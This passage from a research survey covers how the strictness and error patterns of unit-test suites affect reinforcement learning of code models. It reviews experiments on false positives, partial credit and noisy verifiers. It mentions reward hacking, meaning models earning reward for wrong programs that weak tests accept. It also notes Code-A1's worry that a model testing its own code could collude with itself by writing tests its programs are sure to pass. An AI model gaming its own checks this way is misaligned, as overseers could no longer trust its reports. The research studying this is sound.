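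|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (67) | 61 | 63 | 63 |
| Medium (68) | 43 | 40 | 45 |
| Hard (152) | 18 | 23 | 26 |
| All (287) | 122 | 126 | 134 |

With five attempts per problem, the totals were 153, 157 and 163. The stricter suite led by eight problems with one attempt and by six with five. None of the one-attempt lead came from easy problems, which fits the arithmetic of precision on easy and hard problems. The lead is small, however. Sampling new answers from the same two models could shift the totals by several problems, and the researchers report no repeated training runs. They also don't say whether the CodeContests+ run used the repaired checkers. If it didn't, the repairs could account for some of the gain on problems with several valid answers.

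### The gain from tests and the gain from partial credit

Zhang, Yan and colleagues ran a larger comparison, training Qwen3-32B with GRPO. They took about 3,300 CodeContests+ problems that were moderately difficult for the model and built a test suite for each problem with each of several methods, so every run used the same problems. RobustTests has about 200 tests per problem, but the researchers capped every suite at about 40 for training.

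In the main comparison, the run with RobustTests scored 68.39% on LiveCodeBench, and the run with CodeContests+ scored 65.41%. The rewards also differed. The CodeContests+ run used a binary reward, while the RobustTests run gave partial credit: 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise 0.1 times the fraction of tests passed. Further runs separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the reward.

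| Tests used in training | Binary reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 | 66.30 |
| RobustTests without the validator | 66.02 | 67.21 |
| RobustTests | 67.84 | 68.39 |

With a binary reward, the new tests account for 2.43 of the 2.98 points gained, and partial credit adds the other 0.55. On the researchers' Codeforces problems, the new tests raised the score from 35.56 to 38.47, and adding partial credit raised it only to 38.50.

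Li, Liu and colleagues found no reliable benefit from rewarding the pass rate, so even a small gain from partial credit is unexpected. The gain was largest without the validator, where the tests were least reliable, perhaps because partial credit limits the damage from mistaken tests. Setting the partial credit anywhere from 0.05 to 0.20 times the pass rate made little difference, probably because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

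The source of the 2.43-point gain is less clear. RobustTests adds new tests and then groups all the tests by which faulty programs they catch, so that the final 40 cover a variety of failures. Selecting only from the existing CodeContests+ tests in this way raised the score to 66.91%. Adding new tests without this selection raised it to 66.82%. Selecting from existing tests was therefore enough to produce over half of the gain. Selection matters so much partly because the cap removes more than half of a typical CodeContests+ suite. Someone who could run the whole suite during training might gain less.

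Removing the validator lowered performance by 1.82 points under the binary reward, three quarters of the total gain from the tests. The validator rejected around 30% of the generated tests, and a manual check found that about 10% of those it accepted were still invalid. If the invalid tests were spread evenly and each one failed correct programs, fewer than 2% of 40-test suites would contain none, and training with a binary reward would barely work. The invalid tests must be concentrated in certain problems, or many must be harmless because correct programs give the same answer anyway.

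In one of the researchers' examples, an invalid test passes the validator. The program is given a tree and, for each vertex, the sum of its distances to all the others, and must find the length of every edge as a whole number. The sample test is a chain of six vertices with sums 15, 12, 9, 9, 12 and 15. Moving from the first vertex to the second brings five vertices closer and one further away, so the sum should fall by four times the length of the first edge. It falls by 3, which makes the length three quarters. No valid answer exists, and correct programs can print different outputs depending on how they round. The validator checks that the graph is a tree and that the numbers are in range, but it doesn't check that whole-number lengths exist.

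This experiment is also a rare independent evaluation of other groups' methods. Under the same conditions, training with tests made by the HARDTESTS method gave 65.25%, and training with tests that a language model wrote directly gave 65.75%. Both are within half a point of CodeContests+. CodeContests-O did slightly better, at 66.21%. So the more elaborate methods from the previous section had no visible advantage over direct generation for this strong model, at least with 40 tests per problem. Zhang, Yan and colleagues don't report the untrained model's score in these comparisons, so it's hard to say how much training helped overall.

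### Training with suites of increasing strength

If stricter tests improve training, each stricter version of a suite should produce a better model. Cai and colleagues did not test this, because they measured the quality of their suite after each round of feedback but trained only with the final version. Before any feedback, the suite accepted 86.0% of correct programs (its TPR) and rejected 89.4% of incorrect ones (its TNR). After the three rounds, TPR was 89.2%, 89.4% and 89.4%, and TNR was 89.6%, 90.3% and 90.9%. Most of the improvement was in TPR, and nearly all of that gain came in the first round. These figures, too, were measured on the kind of human solutions that guided the revisions.

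They also trained with three sizes of CodeContests+, which gives a different kind of series. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to Codeforces problems, then trained it with GRPO. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 25.1% on LiveCodeBench.

| Suite | Tests per problem | TPR | TNR | LiveCodeBench pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 96 | 85.2 | 81.5 | 27.1 |
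| CodeContests+, small | 25 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 26.5 |
| CodeContests+, medium | 62 | 85.1 | 88.8 | 29.2 |
| CodeContests+, large | 97 | 83.8 | 89.4 | 29.6 |
| CodeContests-O | 40 | 89.4 | 90.9 | 34.6 |

Across the three sizes of CodeContests+, the problems stay the same and the suite gets stricter, while TPR falls slightly. The model's score rises by 2.7 points and then by 0.4. On medium problems, it rises from 12.2% to 16.4% to 19.9%. This is better evidence for strictness than most of the dataset comparisons, because the added tests come from the same source and the fall in TPR would not explain the higher scores. The first two rows fit less well, since the small version of CodeContests+ produced a slightly worse model than the original suite, despite a TNR 4.5 points higher and about the same TPR.

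CodeContests-O then beat the largest version of CodeContests+ by 5.0 points with fewer than half as many tests. Both its TPR and TNR were higher, so the gain can't be credited to strictness alone. The gain also shrank to 0.8 points in the comparison by Zhang, Yan and colleagues, even though their cap of 40 tests removed a large share of the tests in CodeContests+ and very few in CodeContests-O. They used a much stronger model, which may have had less room to improve, but differences between single runs could also explain the smaller gain.

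Of the four groups, only Ruan and colleagues trained a model with the suite from each round of the loop. They used Qwen3-4B, GRPO and the same optimization settings each time. The average in the table covers five scores, from LiveCodeBench, EvalPlus (which combines HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions), Aider-Polyglot and two versions of BigCodeBench.

| Training data | Problems | Tests per problem | LiveCodeBench | Average |
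|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| Round 0 | 18,803 | 10.8 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| Round 1 | 20,867 | 20.9 | 57.2 | 47.2 |
| Round 2 | 21,412 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 48.5 |
| Round 3 | 21,642 | 35.0 | 59.7 | 49.0 |

The average rises with every round, and none of the five scores falls between rounds. These results are the closest thing to a measurement of how the loop's effect depends on the number of rounds. Training with the initial tests added 1.8 points to the untrained model's average, and the three rounds of refinement added another 2.4.

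The number of problems also grows by 15%, so test strength isn't the only thing that changes. Ruan and colleagues drop a problem if it has fewer than five usable tests or if more than 60 of the 64 attempts pass them all. As the tests get harder, problems that were too easy to keep come back into the dataset. Later models therefore train on additional problems as well as stronger tests, and separating the two effects would require a run restricted to the original 18,803 problems.

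It is also uncertain how much stricter the suites became in the sense used here. The share of attempts that passed fell from 43.8% to 31.2% over the rounds. Some of the new failures must be wrong programs, but others could be due to mistaken tests, and the researchers report neither TPR nor TNR. They cite the rising benchmark scores as evidence that the tests are good, which is reasonable, but a suite can improve training on balance and still contain many errors.

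### Test generators as the source of reward

Some researchers train a model to write tests and then use those tests directly as the reward for a second model. *ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains the test writer on wrong programs that its own tests miss. Each time the writer produces a test, ATGEN samples programs from GPT-4o-mini until one passes that test but fails the human-written ones. That program becomes the writer's next target, and the writer earns reward for predicting the correct output and for producing a test that the target fails.

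After training, 74.4% of the tests by the 7-billion-parameter test writer had correct expected outputs, and 37.0% both had correct outputs and made the program in question fail. The figures were 31.8% and 16.2% for UTGen, an earlier generator that learned by imitating a fixed set of examples, and 26.6% and 14.4% for an untrained 7-billion-parameter model.

Li, Dai and colleagues used each of the three generators to reward a 3-billion-parameter programming model. Reward rose highest with ATGEN, which they present as proof that it is the best source of reward. But these curves can't show that the model became a better programmer, because each one measures reward on different tests. If the accuracy figures above held during training, a correct program would pass about 74% of ATGEN's tests and 32% of UTGen's, so two identical models would produce very different curves.

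In the EvolveCoder data, stricter tests lowered the pass rate by more than 12 points on the same programs. A model that trains on stricter tests can therefore improve and still get a lower reward than a model that trains on lenient ones.

The useful evidence from ATGEN is a separate evaluation on APPS and Codeforces problems, where the model trained with ATGEN's rewards scored highest on both. This supports the claim that better tests train better models, but it is weak evidence about strictness because the generators differ so much in how often their expected outputs are wrong. Li, Dai and colleagues also conclude that generated tests can replace human-written ones, but they didn't train a model with human-written tests for comparison, so the size of any performance loss is unknown.

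*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar-looking method, Test Cases Scaling, in which a single model learns to write both programs and tests. At first the model earns reward for any test that agrees with a known-correct program, and later only for tests that also catch one of its own recent wrong programs. The 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 28.6% to 37.0% on LiveCodeBench and from 14.4% to 24.1% on TACO. But the programs were always scored with the dataset's existing tests. The generated tests were used to train the model's test writing and to choose among finished answers. Xu and colleagues report that joint training beats training on programs alone, so practice at finding bugs may itself improve programming.

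*Code-A1* (2026) proposes updating the tests continually while the programming model trains, arguing that fixed tests can't adapt as the model's abilities change. It uses separate models with opposing goals, because a single model that sees its own code while testing it could collude with itself, for instance by writing tests that its programs are sure to pass.

### Returns on a suite that is already strong

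The three sizes of CodeContests+ show diminishing returns to the number of tests. The first 36 extra tests per problem raised accuracy by 2.7 points, and the next 36 raised it by 0.4. The share of wrong programs that the tests reject (TNR) rose by 2.8 points with the first batch and by 0.5 with the second. Accuracy therefore rose by a little under one point per point of TNR both times, so the results don't show diminishing returns to strictness. Two steps from single runs can't establish a rate, but they suggest that returns fall mainly because more tests of the same sort stop finding new errors.

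Tests aimed at particular wrong programs have produced gains no smaller than those in the previous section. Relative to CodeContests+, the CodeHacker tests raised scores by 2.8 points over all 287 problems, and RobustTests raised them by 2.4 with a binary reward. EvolveCoder's successive rounds added 0.6, 1.3 and 0.5 points to the average. On LiveCodeBench, the gain fell from 2.4 points in the second of these rounds to 0.1 in the last, which could be the start of a plateau or just noise.

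The point at which stronger tests stop helping probably depends on how hard the problems are. We can estimate this from the CodeHacker measurements for plain output comparison by assuming that the errors of the model in training are as easy to catch as those of the human programmers. The stronger suite then raises precision from 87% to 96% if half of the model's programs are correct, and from 43% to 74% if only a tenth are. The same improvement in the suite therefore helps much more on hard problems, where fewer programs are correct.

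Mistaken tests also limit how much adding tests can help. As CodeContests+ grew from 25 to 97 tests per problem, TPR fell from 85.7% to 83.8%, and the RobustTests runs without a validator lost most of their gain. Once few wrong programs get through, an extra test catches few more of them but can still reject correct programs. The CodeHacker results suggest that careful validation can keep extra tests useful at least until TNR reaches about 96% on human-written programs. None of these groups trained a model with a suite that they had measured at a higher TNR.

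## The case that weak tests cost little ability

The gains in the previous two sections rest mostly on single training runs, and many are small enough that luck could explain part of them. Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026) repeats the comparison to reduce the effect of luck. Zhang trained a small model ten times on the same beginner-level tasks, five times with the original tests (about three per task) and five times with a stricter set (about 105 per task). The weak tests gave far more reward, but the models trained on them did almost as well on new problems as the models trained on the strict tests. Zhang concludes that, for models of this size, a weak suite distorts the measurement of progress much more than it harms the model.

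### The same tasks with two suites

Zhang took his training tasks from MBPP and the stricter tests from MBPP+. He trained on 250 tasks and scored the models on 292 others, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, using the extended tests for both. In the main experiment, he trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps. To score a model, he had it write eight programs for each held-out task and took the average share that passed. He later repeated the whole experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

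He also preregistered the experiment. Before the main runs, he fixed the split of tasks, the number of runs and steps, and the size of loss he would count as harmful. This stops a researcher from choosing the analysis that gives the most appealing answer.

In the strict runs, the reward came only from the tests that MBPP+ adds to the original ones. For most tasks, the two sets have no tests in common, so the strict suite can accept a program that the original tests reject. Across the 15 strict runs of the three models, only 494 of 39,584 rewarded programs (1.25%) failed the original tests.

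The original tests were also less weak than their number suggests. By Zhang's figures, about 59% of the programs in the weak runs earned reward, and 50% passed both suites. The original tests therefore rejected 82% of the programs that failed at least one suite (41 of every 50). If passing both suites counts as correct, the original tests have a Youden's index of about 0.8, well above zero, where reward would carry no information about correctness.

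### A bound on the loss

Zhang used a non-inferiority test. Its null hypothesis is that the weak suite reduces ability by at least a set margin, here 1.5 percentage points, and the data have to rule that out. In an ordinary significance test, the null hypothesis is that the two suites are equally good. A small, noisy experiment will often fail to reject that hypothesis even when one suite is worse, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that a suite is harmless.

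The strict runs finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.745. The upper end of a 90% interval is also a one-sided 95% bound, so the experiment rules out a loss of 1.5 points from weak tests. Zhang computed the bound in five other ways and got values from 0.70 to 1.07, all below 1.5. He treats each training run as one observation because the same random variation affects all of the thousands of programs from a single run.

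The result is compatible with no loss, a loss of half a point, or a slight advantage for the weak suite. Zhang notes that five runs per suite can't reliably detect true gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points. He therefore claims only that any loss is smaller than the margin, not that the suites are equivalent.

Whether 0.745 points is small depends on how much the models learned. Training raised scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall. A loss equal to the margin would have erased most of that gain, and the bound still allows a loss of about a third of it. Fu and colleagues found a loss of roughly that proportion with TACO's older tests, so Zhang's result doesn't contradict theirs in relative terms.

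The gap between strict and weak runs also differs between the two benchmarks. Zhang's breakdown by task implies that the strict runs led by about 0.6 points on MBPP, whose tasks resemble those in training, while the weak runs were very slightly ahead on HumanEval. The MBPP gap is still small, but it is three times the gap in the overall average.

The upper bound stayed within the margin on both benchmarks for the DeepSeek model. For Llama, it stayed within the margin on HumanEval but not on MBPP, where the interval was wider. The evidence that the loss is below 1.5 points is therefore weaker for Llama.

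### What the weak tests paid for

During training, however, the weak runs earned reward more often than the strict ones, at about 58.8% compared with 50.4%, a gap of 8.37 percentage points. False positives account for the difference. They made up 8.8% of all programs in the weak runs, and subtracting them leaves 50.0%, almost the same as in the strict runs. (Zhang once gives 8.8% as a share of rewarded programs, but his other figures fit only a share of all programs.) Someone who compared the two models by training reward would therefore have preferred the one trained on weak tests.

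A false positive here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. Such a program may still be correct. Zhang first checked two samples by hand. In the first, eight of 24 verdicts depended on faults in the tests, and in the second, he overturned six of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. He then wrote rules for each task and used them to classify all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the Qwen runs.

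The audit confirmed that 1,342 of the programs, or 47.57%, were wrong. The 95% interval, from 36.4% to 60.5%, is wide for so many programs because they cluster by task, and one faulty test can account for dozens of them. The confirmed share had been 68.84% under the first set of rules and 59.91% under a later one. Each new rule could only remove programs from the confirmed count, so the revisions worked against Zhang's claim that the weak suite had rewarded programs with real bugs.

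Many of the other programs failed because the extra tests were faulty:

- One task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters. The reference solution forgets the longest run it has seen, so 48 of the 102 extra tests expect answers that a correct program wouldn't give. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0 instead of 1.
- Another task specifies a whole number as input, but three extra tests supply decimals such as 1000000.0, which crash programs written for whole numbers. Zhang blamed the tests for all 97 false positives on this task.
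- A third asks for the removal of names that start with a lowercase letter. The reference solution also checks the remaining letters, which the task never mentions, and programs that follow the instructions fail 38 of 111 tests.

Other programs were correct but too slow for the large inputs, or failed on a case the task doesn't specify, such as whether an empty string has balanced brackets.

These faults are concentrated in a few tasks. If every task counts equally, the average share of false positives that were wrong programs is 80.8%. So on a typical task most of the false positives were real bugs, while a few tasks with bad extra tests contributed many disputed ones. In the repeat experiments, the share confirmed as wrong was 45.37% for DeepSeek and 62.78% for Llama, although Zhang audited the Llama programs less thoroughly.

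The labels have some outside support. Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far stronger model, to judge programs from the repeat experiments by reading them without running them. About nine times in ten, it would rate a confirmed wrong program as less likely to pass than a correct one.

About 15% of the rewarded programs in the weak runs were counted as false positives, but the audit confirmed only about 7% as wrong. The models were therefore rewarded for wrong programs much less often than the raw count implies. The strict suite also withheld reward from some correct programs. If those false negatives hurt training, they would have lowered the strict runs' scores and made the weak tests look less harmful than they were. Zhang acknowledges that the strict suite has errors, but he didn't train a model with the faulty extra tests repaired, which would separate the effect of those errors from the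 effect of the weak tests.

### Whether training teaches the errors

Zhang argues that the loss is small because the weak suite rewards mistakes the model already makes, and the model doesn't learn new ones. He calls this selection, as opposed to learned exploitation.

Training certainly reinforced some wrong code. In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all the positive reinforcement went to wrong programs. The figures for the other two models were 13.7% and 13.9%.

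False positives did not take up a growing share of the reward, as they should have if this pressure had strengthened the errors. In the Qwen runs, their share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the trend was indistinguishable from zero. The share was also flat for Llama, and it fell for DeepSeek. Before training, Zhang had measured each task's leakiness, which is the share of the untrained model's accepted programs that fail the extra tests. The false positives appeared largely on the tasks with high leakiness.

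He also looked for the errors in the three starting models, before his reinforcement learning. He chose 11 tasks on which trained models repeatedly produced the same rejected output, sampled new programs from the starting models, and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On nine of the 11 tasks, that output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' false positives. Combining the three models' results in other ways gives seven or ten tasks instead of nine.

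This comparison is weaker than it looks. On five of the 11 tasks, Zhang's audit found that most or all of the rejected programs were correct, and an untrained model's correct code failing a faulty test is little evidence of where bugs come from. The result still holds on five of the other six tasks. The comparison also covers only the kind of mistake, not how often the model makes it, so the argument needs the flat trend too.

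Two further checks support the same conclusion. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the models hadn't settled on one program that happened to pass. In the DeepSeek and Llama runs, training did not raise the models' confidence in false positives more than in correct programs of similar length.

GRPO does not guarantee this outcome. Some tasks were so leaky that every accepted program from the untrained model failed the extra tests. On those tasks, 76.8% of the groups contained both passes and failures, so they did affect the model, and 94.6% of the rewarded programs in such groups were false positives. Only 14.9% of these groups contained a correct program, compared with 98.8% on tasks without measured leakiness. The updates on the leakiest tasks therefore mostly reinforced false positives.

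Gupta and Joshi nevertheless list Zhang's false positives among errors that a model can't exploit. They define an error as exploitable if the model can produce it often enough for training to reinforce it, and the models did produce these false positives often on the leakiest tasks. A safer claim is that these models did not exploit the errors during the training they received.

That training was brief. Zhang's totals imply about 6,400 programs per run, or two tasks per step, so each of the 250 tasks came up only about three times in 400 steps. A bug that only one task's tests miss could therefore earn reward in only about three steps, which gives it little opportunity to spread unless the model carries the habit over to similar tasks.

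### Doubling the length of training

Zhang tested whether 400 steps had been too few by training for 800 from the start, again with a preregistered plan. He trained the DeepSeek and Llama models three times with each suite. His main measure was the share of groups in which every accepted program was a false positive, because these groups most clearly push a model towards wrong code.

This share counted as growing only if it rose by more than chance would explain, was higher in the second half of training than in the first, and at least one other measure supported the finding. None of these conditions held. The estimated trend was almost zero for both models, at −0.009 percentage points per 100 steps for DeepSeek and −0.008 for Llama. The share of programs that passed both suites rose, as did held-out accuracy, so the models were still learning.

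The DeepSeek estimate is more informative than the Llama estimate, although the two are similar. The DeepSeek runs had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the full 800 steps. The Llama runs had the same chance of detecting a rise of 1.0 point per 100 steps, or 8 points in total, and would have missed a total rise of four points about 63% of the time. Zhang therefore treats the DeepSeek result as refuting growth of that size and the Llama result only as failing to detect it.

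The Llama runs also provide one piece of contrary evidence, since by one of two estimates false positives rose as a share of all programs, though not as a share of rewarded ones. The rise came early in training, when more programs of every kind were starting to pass the original tests, so it may reflect general improvement.

Zhang didn't extend the Qwen runs, which produced the main result. The longer runs reused the same 250 tasks, so each task would have come up about six times instead of three. That is a fair test of whether the pattern changes soon after 400 steps, but it gives little evidence about runs that repeat a task dozens of times.

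### How far the result extends

Zhang limits his conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and to short tasks. He cites work suggesting that the pressure to exploit tests grows with task length, and he leaves open whether larger models would behave differently. All the training tasks came from MBPP, so the result also depends on that benchmark's mix of bugs.

MBPP may also favour weak tests because it is easy. About half of the programs in Zhang's runs were correct, and about 15% of the rewarded ones were false positives. If only 5% had been correct and the suite had still rejected 82% of wrong programs, more than three quarters of the rewarded programs would have been false positives. The gains in the previous sections came from medium and hard competition problems, so they are compatible with a negligible effect on MBPP.

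The scores may also be biased towards the strict runs, because they came from the same kind of tests that rewarded those runs in training. Since the strict runs led by only 0.20 points, any such bias would strengthen the case that weak tests do little harm to ability. But faulty tests also add noise to the scores, which can hide a real difference.

Zhang responded by rescoring the DeepSeek and Llama models with the original and extra tests together. Scores fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points, but the gap between the suites changed by at most about 0.1. He couldn't rescore the Qwen models because he hadn't kept their individual programs. The rescoring shows that omitting the original tests made little difference, but it still includes the faulty extra tests. Measuring their effect would require an independent set of tests.

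The best hint that weak tests do real harm comes from the held-out tasks on which they would miss the most errors. The untrained Qwen model wrote at least one false positive on 47 of the 128 held-out MBPP tasks. On those 47, the strict runs finished 1.60 points ahead (90% interval 0.37 to 2.82) and led in all five pairs of runs. On the other 81, the gap was close to zero. One would expect this pattern if training with strict tests taught a model to avoid subtle errors, including on new tasks.

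Zhang gives several reasons for caution:

- He divided the held-out tasks this way only after seeing the data. When he accounted for 106 possible ways of drawing the line, the adjusted p-value was between 0.09 and 0.39, depending on the method.
- Five tasks supplied 60% of the gap, and without them the interval included zero.
- The DeepSeek models showed the opposite. On the leaky held-out tasks, the strict runs finished 1.39 points behind, though that result was itself only borderline.
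- The Llama models again favoured the strict suite, but too weakly to count as confirmation.

These points justify treating the gap as a hypothesis but not dismissing it, because harm confined to one sixth of the tasks would barely change the overall average. A new experiment could choose many such tasks in advance and use the results on them as the main measure.

Zhang is also the work's only author, and he discloses that language models wrote and ran the training and analysis code, drafted the paper and reviewed its claims. He had the final say over the design, signed the preregistration and made every ruling in the audit. Models from a second family repeated several of the analyses without seeing the first results, and he is releasing the logs and scripts. Others can check the held-out gap without relying on his judgment because it comes from running tests, but the 47.57% figure depends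 much more on his view of what each task meant.

Independent repetition of Zhang's experiment would help most. Gupta and Joshi's survey of work up to September 2026 lists 16 training experiments with faulty reward checks, and only Zhang's relies on the natural false positives of unit tests. The experiments with other models help check whether the result is specific to Qwen, but they share Zhang's code, tasks and tests.

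### A similar result on larger programs

A later experiment addresses some of the concerns about scale. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to fix reported problems in real software projects. The tasks come from SWE-Gym, a collection based on GitHub, and the model earns reward if its changes pass tests it can't see. These tasks are much longer than MBPP's, and the model works as an agent, so it can explore the project before it submits a fix.

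The researchers first removed or repaired tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. At least 26.1% of the distinct fixes that passed the remaining tests were wrong. They confirmed each wrong fix with a short script that behaved the same with the original code and the reference fix but differently with the model's fix, which showed that the model had broken something. They turned these scripts into new tests for 143 of their 512 training tasks. They then used GRPO to train the model three times with the new tests and three times without them, keeping the tasks otherwise the same.

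On the 143 tasks, the new tests lowered training reward by about 13 points. To find out whether the model had changed in response, Zhang, Xu and colleagues regraded fixes from the runs without the new tests, this time including those tests, and the reward fell by about as much. In the two pairs of runs compared this way, models trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often, averaged over training, than models trained without them. As in the MBPP experiment, stricter tests had a much larger effect on the reward than on the model.

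Adding the new tests also barely changed held-out scores. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of the same kind, both sets of models solved 62.6%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the score was 56.2% without the new tests and 57.3% with them, a difference well within the variation between runs. Replacing tasks whose tests reject correct fixes had a clearer effect, raising scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points on the two benchmarks.

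The researchers warn that three runs per suite are too few to establish that the suites are equivalent. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong fixes, so a model could have learned to write fewer wrong fixes without scoring higher. Zhang's held-out scoring was less prone to this problem because it used the stricter tests.

The new tests were also only a modest improvement. They caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of fixes from training, and nearly three quarters of the tasks received no new tests. Arctic-SWE, another project that Zhang, Xu and colleagues discuss, did get better held-out scores after strengthening the tests on 4,889 tasks it had identified as too lenient. That result comes from single runs and may be partly luck, but Arctic-SWE also changed the tests much more broadly.

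## The case that the pattern of errors matters more than the rate

A test suite that accepts 10% of wrong programs might pass any wrong program at random, one time in ten, or it might pass one particular bug every time and catch all the others. The error rate is the same, but only the bug that always passes earns reward as reliably as a correct program. Gupta and Joshi use this difference to explain why some experiments find faulty rewards harmless and others find them ruinous.

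The best-developed theory covers resampled errors, which are redrawn at random each time a problem comes up, and predicts that they mostly slow learning down. Its main assumption does not hold for persistent errors, which recur whenever the model writes the same program.

### How random errors shrink the training signal

Rad and colleagues begin with a single problem and sort the model's programs into correct and wrong. Let w be the share that is wrong. A correct program earns a reward of 1 with probability TPR, and a wrong one with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. In a large group, the average reward is

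q = (1 − w) × TPR + w × FPR = TPR − wJ

since J is TPR minus FPR. The standard deviation of rewards of 0 and 1 is σ = √(q(1 − q)), so GRPO's expected advantages are

- wJ ÷ σ for correct programs
- −(1 − w)J ÷ σ for wrong programs

and the gap between them is J ÷ σ. Take the earlier example of a suite with a TPR of 0.95 and a J of 0.85, and a model that is right half the time. Correct programs then get an average advantage of +0.85 and wrong ones −0.85, where a perfect suite would give +1 and −1. Some individual programs still get the wrong reward, but over many samples the correct ones come out ahead.

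A small update then changes the share of wrong programs by approximately

change in w = −η × (J ÷ σ) × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The other factors are all positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, w falls towards 0. If J is below 0, wrong programs earn more than correct ones on average, and w rises towards 1. At exactly 0, the reward doesn't favour either kind and w only drifts.

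The same holds when the model has many ways of getting a problem right or wrong, which Rad and colleagues call modes. If J is above 0, the wrong modes fade as a group, and the correct mode that was most common at the start eventually replaces the other correct modes.

### Why the errors may cost only time

According to this equation, w keeps falling until it reaches 0 with any suite whose J is above 0, just as it does with a perfect suite. Such a suite's errors change how fast the model learns ("rate") but not the final result ("fate"). Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

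That estimate fits a model that is right about half the time, but the delay gets much longer as the model improves. Suppose the suite misjudges a quarter of correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.5. When half the programs are wrong, learning runs at half its normal speed. When only 1% are wrong, the same equation gives about a ninth of the normal speed. Almost all programs then deserve the same reward, but false negatives keep the rewards spread out, and GRPO divides by that spread, which slows learning. After n steps, the remaining errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, rather than the 1/n² expected without false negatives. In a run of ordinary length, this delay could easily look like a permanent loss.

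The result rests on several assumptions:

- The chance of a grading error depends only on whether the program is correct, and not on which program it is.
- The updates are small, and the groups are large enough for the averages to hold.
- The model sometimes writes a correct program to begin with. If it never does, there is nothing to reinforce.
- The training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many RLVR set-ups include one, known as a KL penalty. With it, w settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty, and that point depends on J. Random errors then lower the final accuracy as well as the speed.

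The equation also treats each problem separately, whereas a real model carries habits from one problem to another.

### The experiment on Python problems

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program on the tests, then flipped the verdict at random with a chosen probability. They trained for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the problems, with no KL penalty and five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems.

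| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Held-out pass@1 | Change from untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. The gains are roughly proportional to J, with a J of 0.7 producing 73% of the clean gain. But the two settings with a J of 0.3 finished 1.4 points apart, so J alone doesn't determine the speed of learning.

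These results are weaker evidence about where training ends up. Every run with errors finished below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues say they "remain agnostic" about what longer training would do. A noisy run that reached 20.8% would have supported the theory much better.

The collapse at a J of −0.1 is also much faster than the equation predicts. At that J, the model should get worse at no more than about a tenth of the speed at which the clean run improved, yet it lost nearly everything in the time the clean run took to gain 8 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be that the model wrote longer answers as it got worse. Answers that overran the length limit earned nothing, which would have lowered J further.

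### The same error rate in four patterns

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, kept the error rate fixed and varied which verdicts were wrong together. They trained on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each, using GRPO with 16 programs per problem. The reward was the share of tests passed, but an answer without a code block got −0.25 instead. They flipped passes and fails with equal probability and drew new errors each time a problem came up. They evaluated the models on 90 other problems using the true test results.

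The table shows final scores in percent for an error rate of 10%, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 88.4 (4) | 88.4 (3) |
| All tests for the whole group | 88.3 (6) | 89.5 (3) |
| One test for the whole group | 88.1 (2) | 86.9 (1) |
| All tests for one program | 86.3 (2) | 83.5 (1) |
| One test for one program | 85.2 (2) | 86.4 (1) |

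For Qwen3 8B, errors that affected the whole group lowered the score by at most 0.3 points, while errors that affected single programs lowered it by 2.1 to 3.2. The results for GLM4 9B are less orderly, and with so few runs the exact sizes of the drops mean little. Still, 10% of the test results were wrong in every noisy row, so the error rate can't explain the differences between those rows.

A likely reason involves groups in which all 16 programs are correct. Such a group should contribute nothing to the update, and it still contributes nothing if every verdict flips, because the rewards stay equal. If each verdict instead has an independent 10% chance of flipping, there is an 81% chance that at least one flips. When exactly one does, that correct program gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26. These false differences don't favour any particular program on average, but they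 add noise to the updates and become more common as the model improves.

### What happens when a whole group flips

Flipping every reward in a group changes the sign of each advantage but not its size. A reward r becomes 1 − r and the group's mean m becomes 1 − m, so the difference between them changes from r − m to m − r. The standard deviation stays the same.

Let A be the correct advantages and p the chance of a flip. The group gets A with probability 1 − p and −A with probability p, so the expected advantage is

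(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A.

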